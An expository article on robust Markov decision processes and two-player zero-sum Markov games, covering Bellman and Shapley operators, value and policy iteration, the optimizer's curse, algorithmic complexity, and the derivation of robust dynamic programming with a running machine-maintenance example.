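# Robust Markov decision processes and two-player Markov games: worst-case planning and its limits of scale

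## Markov decision processes and the problem of a wrong model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. In each period, the current state and the chosen action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state, and the planner tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s, at first mostly to manage inventories. The standard methods find the best plan for a given set of probabilities. In practice, somebody has to estimate those probabilities, and the resulting plan can perform poorly if the estimates are wrong.

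Two extensions of the ordinary MDP deal with unfavourable conditions. In a robust MDP, the planner replaces the single estimate of the transition probabilities with a set of candidates and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result over that set. In a zero-sum Markov game, the planner faces a second player, whose gain is the planner's loss. The two share much of their mathematics because the worst probabilities in a set affect the planner much as an opponent's moves do.

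### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability for each action.

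To add up an endless sequence of rewards, the model multiplies a reward t periods ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The quantity 1−γ can also be read as the chance in each period that the process stops and yields no further rewards, an older interpretation that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces to the first models of the 1950s. Under this interpretation, a process with γ = 0.9 lasts ten periods on average. The value function v of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward.

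A small example will serve throughout. A machine is either Working or Broken, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run | 10 | Working with probability 0.9, Broken with probability 0.1 |
| Working | Service | 7 | Working |
| Broken | Repair | −20 | Working |

To find what a policy is worth, split the infinite sum into the first reward and everything after it. What comes after is again a discounted sum of the same kind, starting one period later from the next state. So for a policy that picks action π(s) in state s,

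v(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For the policy of always running, the two equations are

v(Working) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.9 v(Working) + 0.1 v(Broken)]
v(Broken) = −20 + 0.9 v(Working).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(Working) = 8.2 / 0.109, or about 75.2, so v(Broken) is about 47.7. Always servicing yields 7 in every period, for a discounted total of 7 / 0.1 = 70.

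The best policy obeys a similar equation with a maximum over actions in it. This is the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ].

The Bellman equation has exactly one solution. No policy, even one that randomises or remembers the past, can do better from any starting state than taking a maximising action in every state. Always running is such an optimal policy. One period of Service followed by running for ever would be worth 7 + 0.9 × 75.2, or about 74.7, slightly less than the 75.2 from always running.

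### Value iteration, and why it converges

The maximum makes the Bellman equation nonlinear, so solving it by substitution is no longer straightforward. Value iteration instead starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. From a guess of zero in both states, the machine's values become 10 and −20 after one round, 16.3 and −11 after two, and 22.2 and −5.3 after three. They slowly approach 75.2 and 47.7.

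The method works because the update is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two value functions to at most a fixed fraction, here γ, of what it was. Let d be the largest gap in any state between two guesses u and v. For a given state and action, the reward is the same under both guesses, so the two right-hand sides differ only by the discounted average of u(s′) − v(s′). The weights in that average are probabilities, which are nonnegative and sum to one, so the average is at most d in size and the discounted difference is at most γd. This bound holds for every action, and if two lists of numbers differ by at most γd entry by entry, their maxima also differ by at most γd. After one update, the gap is therefore at most γd in every state.

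If one of the two guesses is the true solution, which the update leaves unchanged, the error of the other is at most γᵗ times its starting size after t rounds. In the machine example the starting error is 75.2, and the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 85 rounds. With γ = 0.99 and the same starting error, it would take almost 900 rounds, which is why far-sighted problems need more computation. The planner can also tell when to stop without knowing the true solution. Grand-Clément shows that if one more round changes no state's value by more than (1−γ)ε, the current error is at most ε. A policy that is greedy for values with error ε then loses at most 2γε/(1−γ), or 18ε in the example.

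Nothing in the argument required the probabilities to be correct. Value iteration converges just as surely on a wrong model.

### How estimates mislead an optimiser

Most planners estimate probabilities by counting. If the machine broke in 100 of 1,000 periods of running, the estimated probability of a breakdown in one period is 0.1. Together, these single best estimates make up the nominal model. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) described the usual practice as ignoring the statistical error in the estimates and planning as if they were true.

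If running the machine breaks it with probability p, always running is worth (10 − 18p) / (0.1 + 0.09p) from the Working state. This is 75.2 at p = 0.1 and 64.3 at p = 0.15, and the two policies tie at about p = 0.123. An error in p of little more than two percentage points is therefore enough to make the planner choose the wrong policy. Because the same p applies in every future period, a small error accumulates, and it matters more the closer γ is to 1.

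Errors in opposite directions cancel out, or nearly so, for a policy fixed in advance, but not for one that the planner picks because it looks best. Suppose the true p is 0.15, so that servicing is right, and the planner has only 20 periods of running to learn from. If the record shows three or more breakdowns, the planner services the machine and correctly expects 70. If it shows two or fewer, which happens about 40% of the time, the planner runs the machine, expects at least 75.2 and gets 64.3. Overestimates of p lead the planner to choose Service, whose value does not depend on p, so only underestimates distort the forecast. Averaged over all possible records, the forecast is 74.7 and the result is 67.7.

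Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is closely related to the winner's curse in economics. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the optimizer's curse arises even when the estimate for each single policy is unbiased.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) measured the effect in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, using data from a mail-order clothing firm. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million customer-periods, in each of which the firm had either mailed a catalogue or not. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how often they had bought and how much they had spent, and set the discount factor γ to 0.98. On the full data, the firm's existing mailing policy was worth $28.54 per customer, averaged over the states, and the best possible policy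 was worth $33.59.

To imitate a firm with less data, they then fitted a model to a random 1% of the records, about 1.6 million observations, and computed the optimal policy for that model. The policy's value in the model exceeded its value on the held-back records by an average of about 6.3% of $33.59, or roughly $2.10. This is about two fifths of the gain the best policy offered over the existing one. Both values came from records, not from a field trial in which catalogues went out under the new plans. The average error was far smaller for the firm's existing policy, which nobody had chosen by optimising on the sample. Across 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations, its mean estimated value was $28.65 against the true $28.54, a difference that chance could explain.

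Holding back data corrects the estimate of a policy's value but doesn't improve the policy itself. With a fifth of the records used for fitting, the computed policies still fell about 0.9% short of the best one, and Mannor and colleagues thought a general remedy unlikely because the missing information is not in the sample. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly argues that later corrections for the bias give more accurate estimates of a poor policy's value without helping anyone find a better policy.

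### Planning for the average and planning for the worst

The other response is to change what the planner optimises. Iyengar borrows a distinction from decision analysis between "uncertainty", where the probabilities are known, and "ambiguity", where they are not. An ordinary MDP handles uncertainty by taking expectations. There are two main options for handling ambiguity.

Expected-value planning averages over the candidate models as well. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and the planner must commit to one policy. Always running is worth 87.1 in the first case and 64.3 in the second, about 75.7 on average, so the planner runs the machine. The difficulty is knowing how likely each value of p is. In 2003 Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that this Bayesian approach needs a full prior distribution over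 the transition probabilities, which practitioners rarely have.

Worst-case planning needs only the list of candidates, called the uncertainty set. The planner judges each policy by its value under the worst member of the set and picks the policy for which that value is highest:

max over π of [ min over P in the set of v(s) under π and P ].

Running scores 64.3 and servicing 70, so this planner chooses servicing. The 64.3 is still an expectation over breakdowns; only the choice among models is pessimistic. An adversary is often imagined as making that choice, and in Shapley's 1953 game the adversary becomes a real second player. In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary's minimisation is nested inside the planner's maximisation.

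If p is really 0.05, the cautious planner gives up 17.1 by servicing. If p is really 0.3, which is outside the set, 64.3 is not a lower bound on the value of running. The performance of worst-case planning therefore depends heavily on the set, which should be just wide enough to include the true value of p.

### Four senses of scale

So far, each state has had its own stored value. The contraction proof relies on this tabular representation because an update must be free to set each state's value separately. One round of value iteration takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations for |S| states and |A| actions. This is trivial for one machine, but a workshop of ten machines, each Working or Broken, has 1,024 joint states, and a workshop of twenty has 1,048,576. With twenty machines, a single round can take about a trillion multiplications for each joint action, and the number of joint actions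 also multiplies with each added machine. Richard Bellman, who founded dynamic programming, called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The most familiar measure of a problem's size is its number of states, which affects robust planning as much as ordinary planning. Iyengar set this difficulty aside by considering only problems whose ordinary version takes little computation to solve. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, judged that models of real-life problems are typically far too large for the exact robust methods, and used approximation instead.

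Linear function approximation represents a state's value as a weighted sum of a few fixed features of the state, v(s) ≈ w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). For the workshop, one feature might be the number of broken machines, and a handful of weights would replace a million table entries. A neural representation passes a description of the state through layers of adjustable weights with simple nonlinear functions between them, so training shapes the features as well as the final sum. Both methods save memory and generalize from one state to similar ones, but they cannot set each value separately. An exact update may therefore produce a function that no choice of weights can express, and the convergence proof no longer applies as it stands.

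The mailing records also suggest that adding data reduces the error slowly. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) measured the typical error in the estimated value of the firm's existing policy. It was 6.4% with 0.66 million transitions and 2.9% with 16.26 million. About 25 times as much data cut the error by only slightly more than half, whereas the usual square-root rule predicts a fivefold reduction. The 2.9% figure is rough because the records divide into only about ten segments of 16.26 million transitions. The model had only 64 states and two actions, and a more detailed description of the customers would have spread the same records over many more possible transitions.

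The shape of the uncertainty set can make even a small tabular problem hard to solve. Suppose the state Working is split into New and Worn, each with its own unknown breakdown probability. If the adversary can choose the two probabilities independently, the set is rectangular, meaning that a choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other. The planner can then find the worst case one state at a time. If a single unknown, such as the quality of the lubricant, drives both probabilities, the choices are linked and the planner can no longer treat each state separately. For general sets the robust problem is NP-hard, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, citing Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. The problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, which are the easy case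 in most of optimisation. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in full generality, a fixed-point equation like Bellman's can solve the problem only if the set is rectangular or of a looser type that links the actions within one state.

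## Shapley's two-player game of 1953 and the algorithms that followed

A fixed-point equation like Bellman's also works when a second player affects what happens. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced this two-player model, which computer scientists now usually call a zero-sum Markov game. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action in every state.

### Simultaneous moves and a chance of stopping

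The game has finitely many states. In state s, the planner picks an action a and the adversary picks an action b, neither seeing the other's choice. The adversary pays the planner r(s,a,b), which may be negative. The game then stops with some positive probability. Otherwise, the next state is drawn from a distribution that depends on s, a and b.

Because there are finitely many states and actions, the stopping probabilities have a minimum. The chance that the game is still running after t steps thus shrinks at least geometrically, and the expected total payoff stays finite without discounting. As in an MDP, a constant stopping probability of 1−γ is equivalent to discounting by γ. Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that later authors worked with the discounted version.

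### The value of a matrix game

Suppose first that the game lasts a single step. The payoffs then form a matrix, with a row for each of the planner's actions and a column for each of the adversary's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the planner picks either row with certainty, the adversary can choose the column that pays 0 in that row. The planner does better by randomising. If the planner picks row 1 with probability x, the expected payoff is 3x against column 1 and 1−x against column 2. The smaller of these is largest when the two are equal, at x = 1/4, and the planner's expected payoff is then 3/4 whatever the adversary does. The adversary can hold the planner to 3/4 by playing column 1 with probability 1/4.

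John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal in every matrix game if both players may randomise. This common number is the value of the game, written val. Linear programming finds it by maximising a number w such that the planner's expected payoff is at least w in every column.

If no entry of the matrix falls, val can't fall, because the planner's old probabilities still guarantee at least as much. Adding a constant c to every entry adds c to val.

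### Shapley's operator

In a longer game, each pair of actions brings an immediate payoff and a claim on the future. Given a guess v at the value of each state, Shapley's operator T puts both into one matrix per state and solves it:

(Tv)(s) = val [ r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a,b) v(s′) ],

where the bracket holds one entry for each pair (a,b). If the adversary has only one action, val is a plain maximum and the Bellman equation returns.

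The contraction proof for MDPs carries over with little change. If d is again the largest gap between two guesses u and v, the two matrices in a given state differ by at most γd in every entry. Adding γd to every entry of the matrix for v makes each entry at least as large as the corresponding entry for u. The value for u is therefore at most γd above the value for v, and the same argument with u and v exchanged shows that it is at most γd below. Applying T repeatedly converges to a single fixed point v\* from any starting guess.

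It remains to show that the players can secure v\*. In each state, the planner randomises with the probabilities that are optimal for the matrix built from v\*. Suppose first that the game ends after n steps with a final reward of v\* for the state reached. At the last step, these probabilities guarantee at least v\*(s) on average, because v\* is a fixed point. One step earlier the planner faces the same kind of matrix and again secures v\*(s), and so on back to the start. The real game continues after n steps, but that changes the total by at most γⁿ times a constant. Since n can be as large as we like, the planner secures v\*(s) against any adversary, even one who remembers the whole past. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the adversary can hold the planner to v\*(s).

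Each player therefore has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as in an MDP. Game theorists call this a stationary strategy. Unlike in an MDP, the player may have to choose actions at random to play optimally.

### A two-state game with an irrational value

Raghavan illustrates the method with a game in which γ = 0.5. State 1 has the payoff matrix above. If the players' choices lead to a diagonal entry, where the payoffs are 3 and 1, they stay in state 1. Otherwise they move to state 2, and every payoff from then on is 0.

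With a guess v for state 1, the matrix has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A matrix with p and q on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value pq/(p+q), and the planner plays row 1 with probability q/(p+q). One round of value iteration therefore replaces v by

(3 + v/2)(1 + v/2) / (4 + v).

Starting from a guess of 0, this gives 0.75, 0.977, 1.043 and 1.063. The error eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.29 each round, faster than the guaranteed 0.5, because under optimal play the game stays in state 1 only about 58% of the time.

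At the fixed point, v(4 + v) = (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2), which simplifies to 0.75v² + 2v − 3 = 0. The positive root is v = (−2 + √13)/1.5, or about 1.070. The planner plays row 1 with probability (√13 − 3)/2, about 30%, compared with 25% in the one-step game. Either match now also lets the game continue, which makes the two matches closer in relative value, so the planner plays row 2 less often.

The value of this game is irrational, even though every number in its description is rational. That can't happen in an MDP, where the optimal policy's values solve a set of linear equations. In the game, the planner's unknown probabilities multiply the unknown future values, which produces the squared term. An algorithm limited to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can't produce √13 from rational data, so it can only approximate the game's value.

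Raghavan lists several classes of game that avoid the problem. In one of them, only the adversary's actions affect the transitions. The planner's guarantee in column b then reads

Σ π(a|s) r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b) v(s′) ≥ v(s),

with the first sum over the planner's actions and the second over next states. The unknown probabilities π(a|s) now multiply only known rewards, and a single linear program solves the entire game exactly.

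### Policy iteration with two players

Value iteration solves every state's matrix game but keeps only the values, not the policies. For MDPs, policy iteration makes better use of the policies. It computes the current policy's full long-run value from linear equations, then switches to the policy that is greedy for those values. In the machine example, Service has a value of 70 from Working, and the Broken state is worth 43. Running for one period and then returning to Service would give 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 43), or 70.6, so the planner switches to Run. Run has a value of 75.2 and no further switch helps, so the method stops after two evaluations, compared with the 85 rounds given by the error bound for value iteration.

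Hoffman and Karp extended policy iteration to Markov games in 1966. Each round solves the matrix games for the current values and fixes one player's policy. The other player then faces an ordinary MDP, and the value of the best reply becomes the next guess. In the two-state game, the first round fixes the planner's policy to play row 1 with probability 25%. An adversary who always answers with column 1 holds that policy to a value of 0.857. The method converges, but every evaluation requires solving a complete MDP. Bertsekas (2021) identifies this as the method's main weakness in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*.

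In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed fixing both policies. With no choices left to either player, the evaluation is only a set of linear equations. On the two-state game the gain in speed is large:

| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman–Karp | Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75000 | 0.85714 | 1.09091 |
| 2 | 0.97697 | 1.03448 | 1.07037 |
| 3 | 1.04332 | 1.06452 | 1.07037 |
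| 4 | 1.06255 | 1.06942 | 1.07037 |

Raghavan reports similar results from Breton's doctoral experiments on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state. The Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method was the fastest whenever it converged.

This algorithm doesn't always converge. One example is a game with a single state besides the end state and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The planner can Hold, which gives it a reward of 1 and continues the game, or Press. If the planner presses, the adversary can either give it 2 and continue the game or give it 15 and end the game. The game's value is 15, which the planner gets by pressing immediately if the adversary then ends the game. Holding for one step first would give the planner only 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, and if the adversary continued the game after a press, it would lose 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5.

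From a guess of 0, the adversary prefers to pay 2, and the planner presses. The method evaluates this pair of policies as if both lasted forever, which gives 20. With a future worth 20, the adversary would rather pay 15 and end the game, so the planner prefers to hold, for an apparent 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Holding forever is worth 10. With a future worth only 10, the adversary goes back to paying 2 and the planner presses again, which returns the evaluation to 20. The guesses alternate between 10 and 20 and never reach the game's value of 15. Hoffman–Karp solves this game in one round because it lets the adversary choose the best long-run reply to Press.

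Geometrically, the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method is Newton's method. It replaces T with a straight line that matches it at the current guess, then jumps to the line's fixed point. In an MDP with rewards, T is a maximum of straight lines, so it bends only upwards and each line lies on or below it. After the first jump, the values rise until they reach the solution. In a game, the adversary's minimisation makes T bend downwards in places, so the jumps can overshoot in both directions. Bertsekas uses this kind of picture to explain a cycling example that van der Wal found in the 1970s.

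Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved that the method converges under a condition on the transitions. In each state, the players' choices can change the probability of each next state by some maximum amount, and these maximum amounts must add up to at most (1−γ)/γ. With γ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.11, so the condition holds only if the players have very little influence over the next state. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the method converged in the two-state game, where the total is 2 and the limit is 1.

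### Repairs

Bertsekas keeps the cheap evaluation but separates the two players' choices. The planner first chooses a probability for each action, and the adversary then chooses an action knowing those probabilities. Each half-step has its own value function. Written for rewards, with x for the planner's probabilities and v₁ and v₂ for the two value functions, the equations are

v₁(s) = (1/β) max over x of v₂(s,x)

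v₂(s,x) = min over b of Σ x(a) [ r(s,a,b) + γβ Σ P(s′|s,a,b) v₁(s′) ].

The scaling number β lies strictly between 1 and 1/γ. It spreads the discounting over both half-steps, so that each one contracts. With γ = 0.9, setting β to about 1.054 makes each half-step contract by a factor of about 0.949. Multiplying v₁ by β recovers the value of the original game. Although x varies continuously, v₂ has at most one linear piece per adversary action, so a finite table can store it.

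The algorithm evaluates policies with an update that remains a contraction whatever the players' current policies are. Its convergence proof relies on that contraction and doesn't need the policies to improve at every round, an improvement that the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method doesn't guarantee. Different processors can also update different groups of states at different times.

An earlier repair, proposed by Filar and Tolwinski in 1991, shortens each Newton step until the squared difference between v and Tv has fallen by a required amount. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) gives a three-state game with γ = 0.6 on which this repair fails, because the search for a suitable step length never ends. The squared difference has a kink at the starting point, and no step in the chosen direction, however short, reduces it enough.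 Only the adversary has a choice in this game, and only in one state, so the failure doesn't require two active players.

Badger and colleagues propose a method that tests each jump before accepting it. In its simplest form, it accepts the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak evaluation only if the largest difference between v and Tv has shrunk by at least the factor γ, and otherwise takes one step of value iteration. In the Hold-or-Press game, it accepts the jump from 0 to 20 but rejects the jump to 10. Six steps of value iteration then lower the guess to 15.3, and the next evaluation gives exactly 15. In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as value iteration.

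In tests on large Markov games, the new method took a median of 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. On large robust inventory problems, where the second player stands for errors in the model, the new method's median was under 90 seconds and value iteration's was about six and a half hours. The original Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method was about as fast as the new one, but it fell into a cycle on inventory problems.

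All of these methods still have to solve the matrix games. Badger and colleagues bound the number of operations this takes in each round. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of actions if both players have equally many. If all ten machines in a workshop are working and the planner can run or service each one, the planner has 1,024 joint actions. Against an adversary with as many actions, the bound is about 10¹¹ operations for that one state.

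### When the players take turns

Players need to randomise because they choose simultaneously. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so every matrix has a single row or a single column and its value is a maximum or a minimum. Both players therefore have optimal policies that don't randomise. Once those policies are known, the values solve linear equations, so they are rational if the game's data are rational.

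The order of moves can greatly change a game's value. If the planner in the two-state game had to reveal the row first, the adversary would always choose the column that gives a reward of 0, and the game's value would be 0. If the adversary had to reveal the column first, it would do best to choose column 2. The planner would match it every time and collect 1 per step, for a value of 2. With simultaneous moves, the value is 1.070.

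Turn-based games also have much better guarantees on computing time. Yinyu Ye showed that policy iteration solves an MDP with n states and m actions in total after at most on the order of (mn/(1−γ)) log(n/(1−γ)) rounds. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, built on this result to analyse the turn-based form of the Hoffman–Karp method. They removed the factor n and proved that the improved bound also holds for two players. For a fixed γ, the method is therefore strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations*, have since improved the rate for discounted games by a logarithmic factor.

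The restriction to a fixed γ matters because the bound grows with 1/(1−γ). A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about fifty binary digits to write down, but it makes 1/(1−γ) about 10¹⁵.

### Turn-based games without discounting

Without discounting, the planner may want to maximise the long-run average reward, as in a mean-payoff game, or the probability of ever reaching a target state, as in what Anne Condon called a simple stochastic game. Standard reductions turn simple stochastic games into discounted problems with γ extremely close to 1, where value iteration can take exponentially many rounds. Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan asked in 1988 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for mean-payoff games, as *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) recounts. The question is still open in late 2026, but the best known algorithms have become much faster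 in theory.

The first big advance concerned parity games, a subclass of mean-payoff games that arises in software verification. In 2017 Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, solved them in time of order n^(log m + 6), for n positions and m distinct priorities. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial because its exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Feodorov and Haslebacher found the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for the broader classes in 2026, according to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026).

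In October 2026 the broader classes also gained a quasi-polynomial algorithm. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) describes a method that works for any update that contracts the largest gap between two value functions, including Shapley's operator. The algorithm keeps a box that is certain to contain the fixed point, with one side per state. In each round it determines which end of each side it can safely trim, and shortens every side by an eighth. It chooses the end by solving many problems with half as many states, each of which gives only weak evidence, and taking a majority vote of the answers.

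For n states and an error of ε, the running time is at most log(1/((1−γ)ε)) raised to a constant multiple of log² n. The discount factor enters only through a logarithm, so the running time no longer grows explosively as γ approaches 1. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm solves simple stochastic games exactly and approximates the values of Shapley's simultaneous games. The advance is so far theoretical, since a running time of n^(log² n), with constants ignored, is about 10¹⁴³ steps for 1,000 states.

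Soleymani and Farina also note that OpenAI released quasi-polynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games at about the same time. These algorithms rely on the fact that raising the value of one state never lowers the updated value of another, a property the more general algorithm doesn't need.

A month later, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, still described a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games as a major open problem. Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, had announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, but Soleymani and Farina, writing eleven months later, mention only quasi-polynomial ones. Even a correct polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would not by itself provide one for mean-payoff games, since no polynomial-time method is known for converting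 mean-payoff games into parity games.

Games with simultaneous moves and no discounting are even harder. When the planner wants to reach a target, a near-optimal policy may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponentially many digits. For long-run averages, near-optimal play may require unlimited memory. But Asadi and Chatterjee proved that, given a suitable certificate, an approximate value can be verified in polynomial time. Approximation is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, in contrast to robust planning with general uncertainty sets.

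Deciding exactly whether the value is at least a given number looks harder. Asadi and Chatterjee showed that it is at least as hard as deciding whether an integer is positive when the integer is described only by a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces it. A short list can produce an enormous number. For example, squaring 2 thirty times in a row gives a number with more than 300 million digits.

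## Robust dynamic programming: planning against the worst transition probabilities, 1973–2005

Shapley's game has a real opponent. Twenty years after he introduced it, operations researchers began to use an imagined opponent to represent errors in estimated transition probabilities. The first methods either lacked proofs or needed too much computation, and a full theory did not appear until 2005.

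### Early methods, 1973–2001

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, studied discounted MDPs whose transition probabilities the planner doesn't know exactly. In their game version, an adversary picks the probabilities from a given set, and a variant of policy iteration finds the policy with the best worst case. They also solved the max-max problem, in which the probabilities are as favourable as the set allows. They used the two solutions to get lower and upper bounds for a Bayesian version of the problem.

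The hard step was finding a policy's value under its worst probabilities. Satia and Lave started from some probabilities in the set, computed the policy's values under them, looked for the probabilities that were worst for those values, and repeated this until nothing changed. Iyengar later pointed out that they hadn't shown the loop converges. They also hadn't explicitly proved that the solution of their main equation is the best worst-case value.

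White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the possible probabilities for each state and action by a list of linear inequalities. An inequality can express a statistical confidence limit or a verbal judgement, such as that a breakdown is less likely than not. With this description, each round of updates requires solving a linear program for every state and action. Iyengar judged that the early methods needed at least an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary dynamic programming, and that their inventors hadn't explained how to construct the sets of possible probabilities.

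Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, used simpler sets, with a lower and an upper bound on each probability and reward, so each state has an interval of possible values. For example, if the machine's breakdown probability lies between 0 and 0.2, the policy of always running it has a value between 54.2 and 100 from the Working state. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), proved that the method converges in a polynomial number of rounds for a fixed discount factor. Nilim and El Ghaoui objected that intervals can represent statistical error very poorly and so lead to overcautious policies.

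Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, showed that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general but tractable for convex sets of models. Tractability also requires the adversary's choices in different states to be independent. Bagnell and colleagues described a game whose equilibrium gives the worst-case value, but according to Nilim and El Ghaoui, they stated the key recursion without proof and proposed no specific algorithm.

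### The robust objective

From a starting state s, the robust planner wants to achieve

v\*(s) = max over π of min over P of E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where s₀ = s and P ranges over the uncertainty set. The policy π may depend on the whole history. The adversary sees π and then picks the transition probabilities for every period.

In this form, both sides have to choose an infinitely long plan. To break the problem into single periods, Iyengar assumed a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the probabilities for each state and action vary independently within their own set, U(s,a). The probabilities chosen in one period also don't restrict those chosen later. For example, if the breakdown probabilities of the New and the Worn machine can each lie anywhere in an interval, the possible pairs fill a rectangle, but if the lubricant determines both, the pairs lie on a curve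 inside it.

### Deriving the robust Bellman equation

Take a policy π that depends only on the current state, and let a be its action in state s. Let p be the adversary's choice for the first period and q all its later choices. Splitting off the first reward gives

v^π(s) = min over p and q of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v^π(s′; q) ],

where v^π(s′; q) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onward if the adversary plays q. This step is only arithmetic and holds for any uncertainty set.

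The next step uses rectangularity, and uses it twice. The choice of p leaves the possible q unchanged, so the adversary can find the worst q without regard to p. The choices that follow one next state also don't restrict those that follow another, so a single q can be the worst for every next state at once. The minimum over q can therefore move inside the sum:

v^π(s) = r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) v^π(s′).

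It remains to maximise over policies. Whatever the first action and the first transition were, the planner and the adversary face the same problem from s′ onward, worth v\*(s′). The planner therefore only has to choose the current action:

v\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) v\*(s′) ].

This is the robust Bellman equation, and the minimisation over p is its inner problem. The robust Bellman operator maps any guess v to the value of the right-hand side with v in place of v\*.

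If the adversary's choices are linked, the equation still has a solution, but it is only a lower bound on the true worst-case value. This is because moving the minimum inside the sum lets the adversary combine choices that can't occur together, such as good lubricant in one state and bad lubricant in the next. In *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, Shapiro (2014) showed that, under general conditions, this bound is the exact worst case for another set of distributions, which can contain the original set.

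### The machine with an uncertain breakdown probability

Suppose the planner knows only that p, the probability that a running machine breaks in one period, lies between 0 and 0.2. The Broken state is worth less than the Working state, so the worst choice for Run is always p = 0.2. Always running is then worth

(10 − 18 × 0.2) / (0.1 + 0.09 × 0.2) = 6.4 / 0.118,

or about 54.2 from the Working state. Always servicing is still worth 70, with 43 in the Broken state. Those two values satisfy the robust Bellman equation, because running for one period would be worth only 10 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 43), or about 68.1. The robust planner therefore services the machine.

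This decision depends only on whether the upper end of the interval exceeds 0.1235, the breakdown probability at which the two policies tie. With an upper end of 0.12, running is guaranteed to be worth at least 70.8, so the planner runs the machine. With an upper end of 0.13, the guarantee falls to 68.6, so the planner services the machine instead.

If the true p is 0.1, as in the nominal model, the robust policy earns 70 where running would have earned 75.2, a loss of 5.2. The robust policy earns 30 less than running if the machine never breaks, and 15.8 more if p is 0.2.

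### Why robust value iteration converges

The robust Bellman operator is a contraction with the same factor γ as the ordinary one. Let d be the largest gap in any state between two guesses u and v of the value function. For a given state and action, let p be the worst transition probabilities for v. Under p, the average of u is at most d above the average of v. The minimum average of u over all allowed probabilities is no higher than its average under p, so it is at most d above the minimum for v. Swapping u and v gives the same bound in the other direction. The rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary MDPs.

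Repeating the update therefore converges to a unique fixed point v\* from any starting guess. The argument doesn't require U(s,a) to be convex, so the set can be a short list of candidate models. Iyengar's version also covers sets in which no choice attains the worst case, by using choices that come within a small ε of it.

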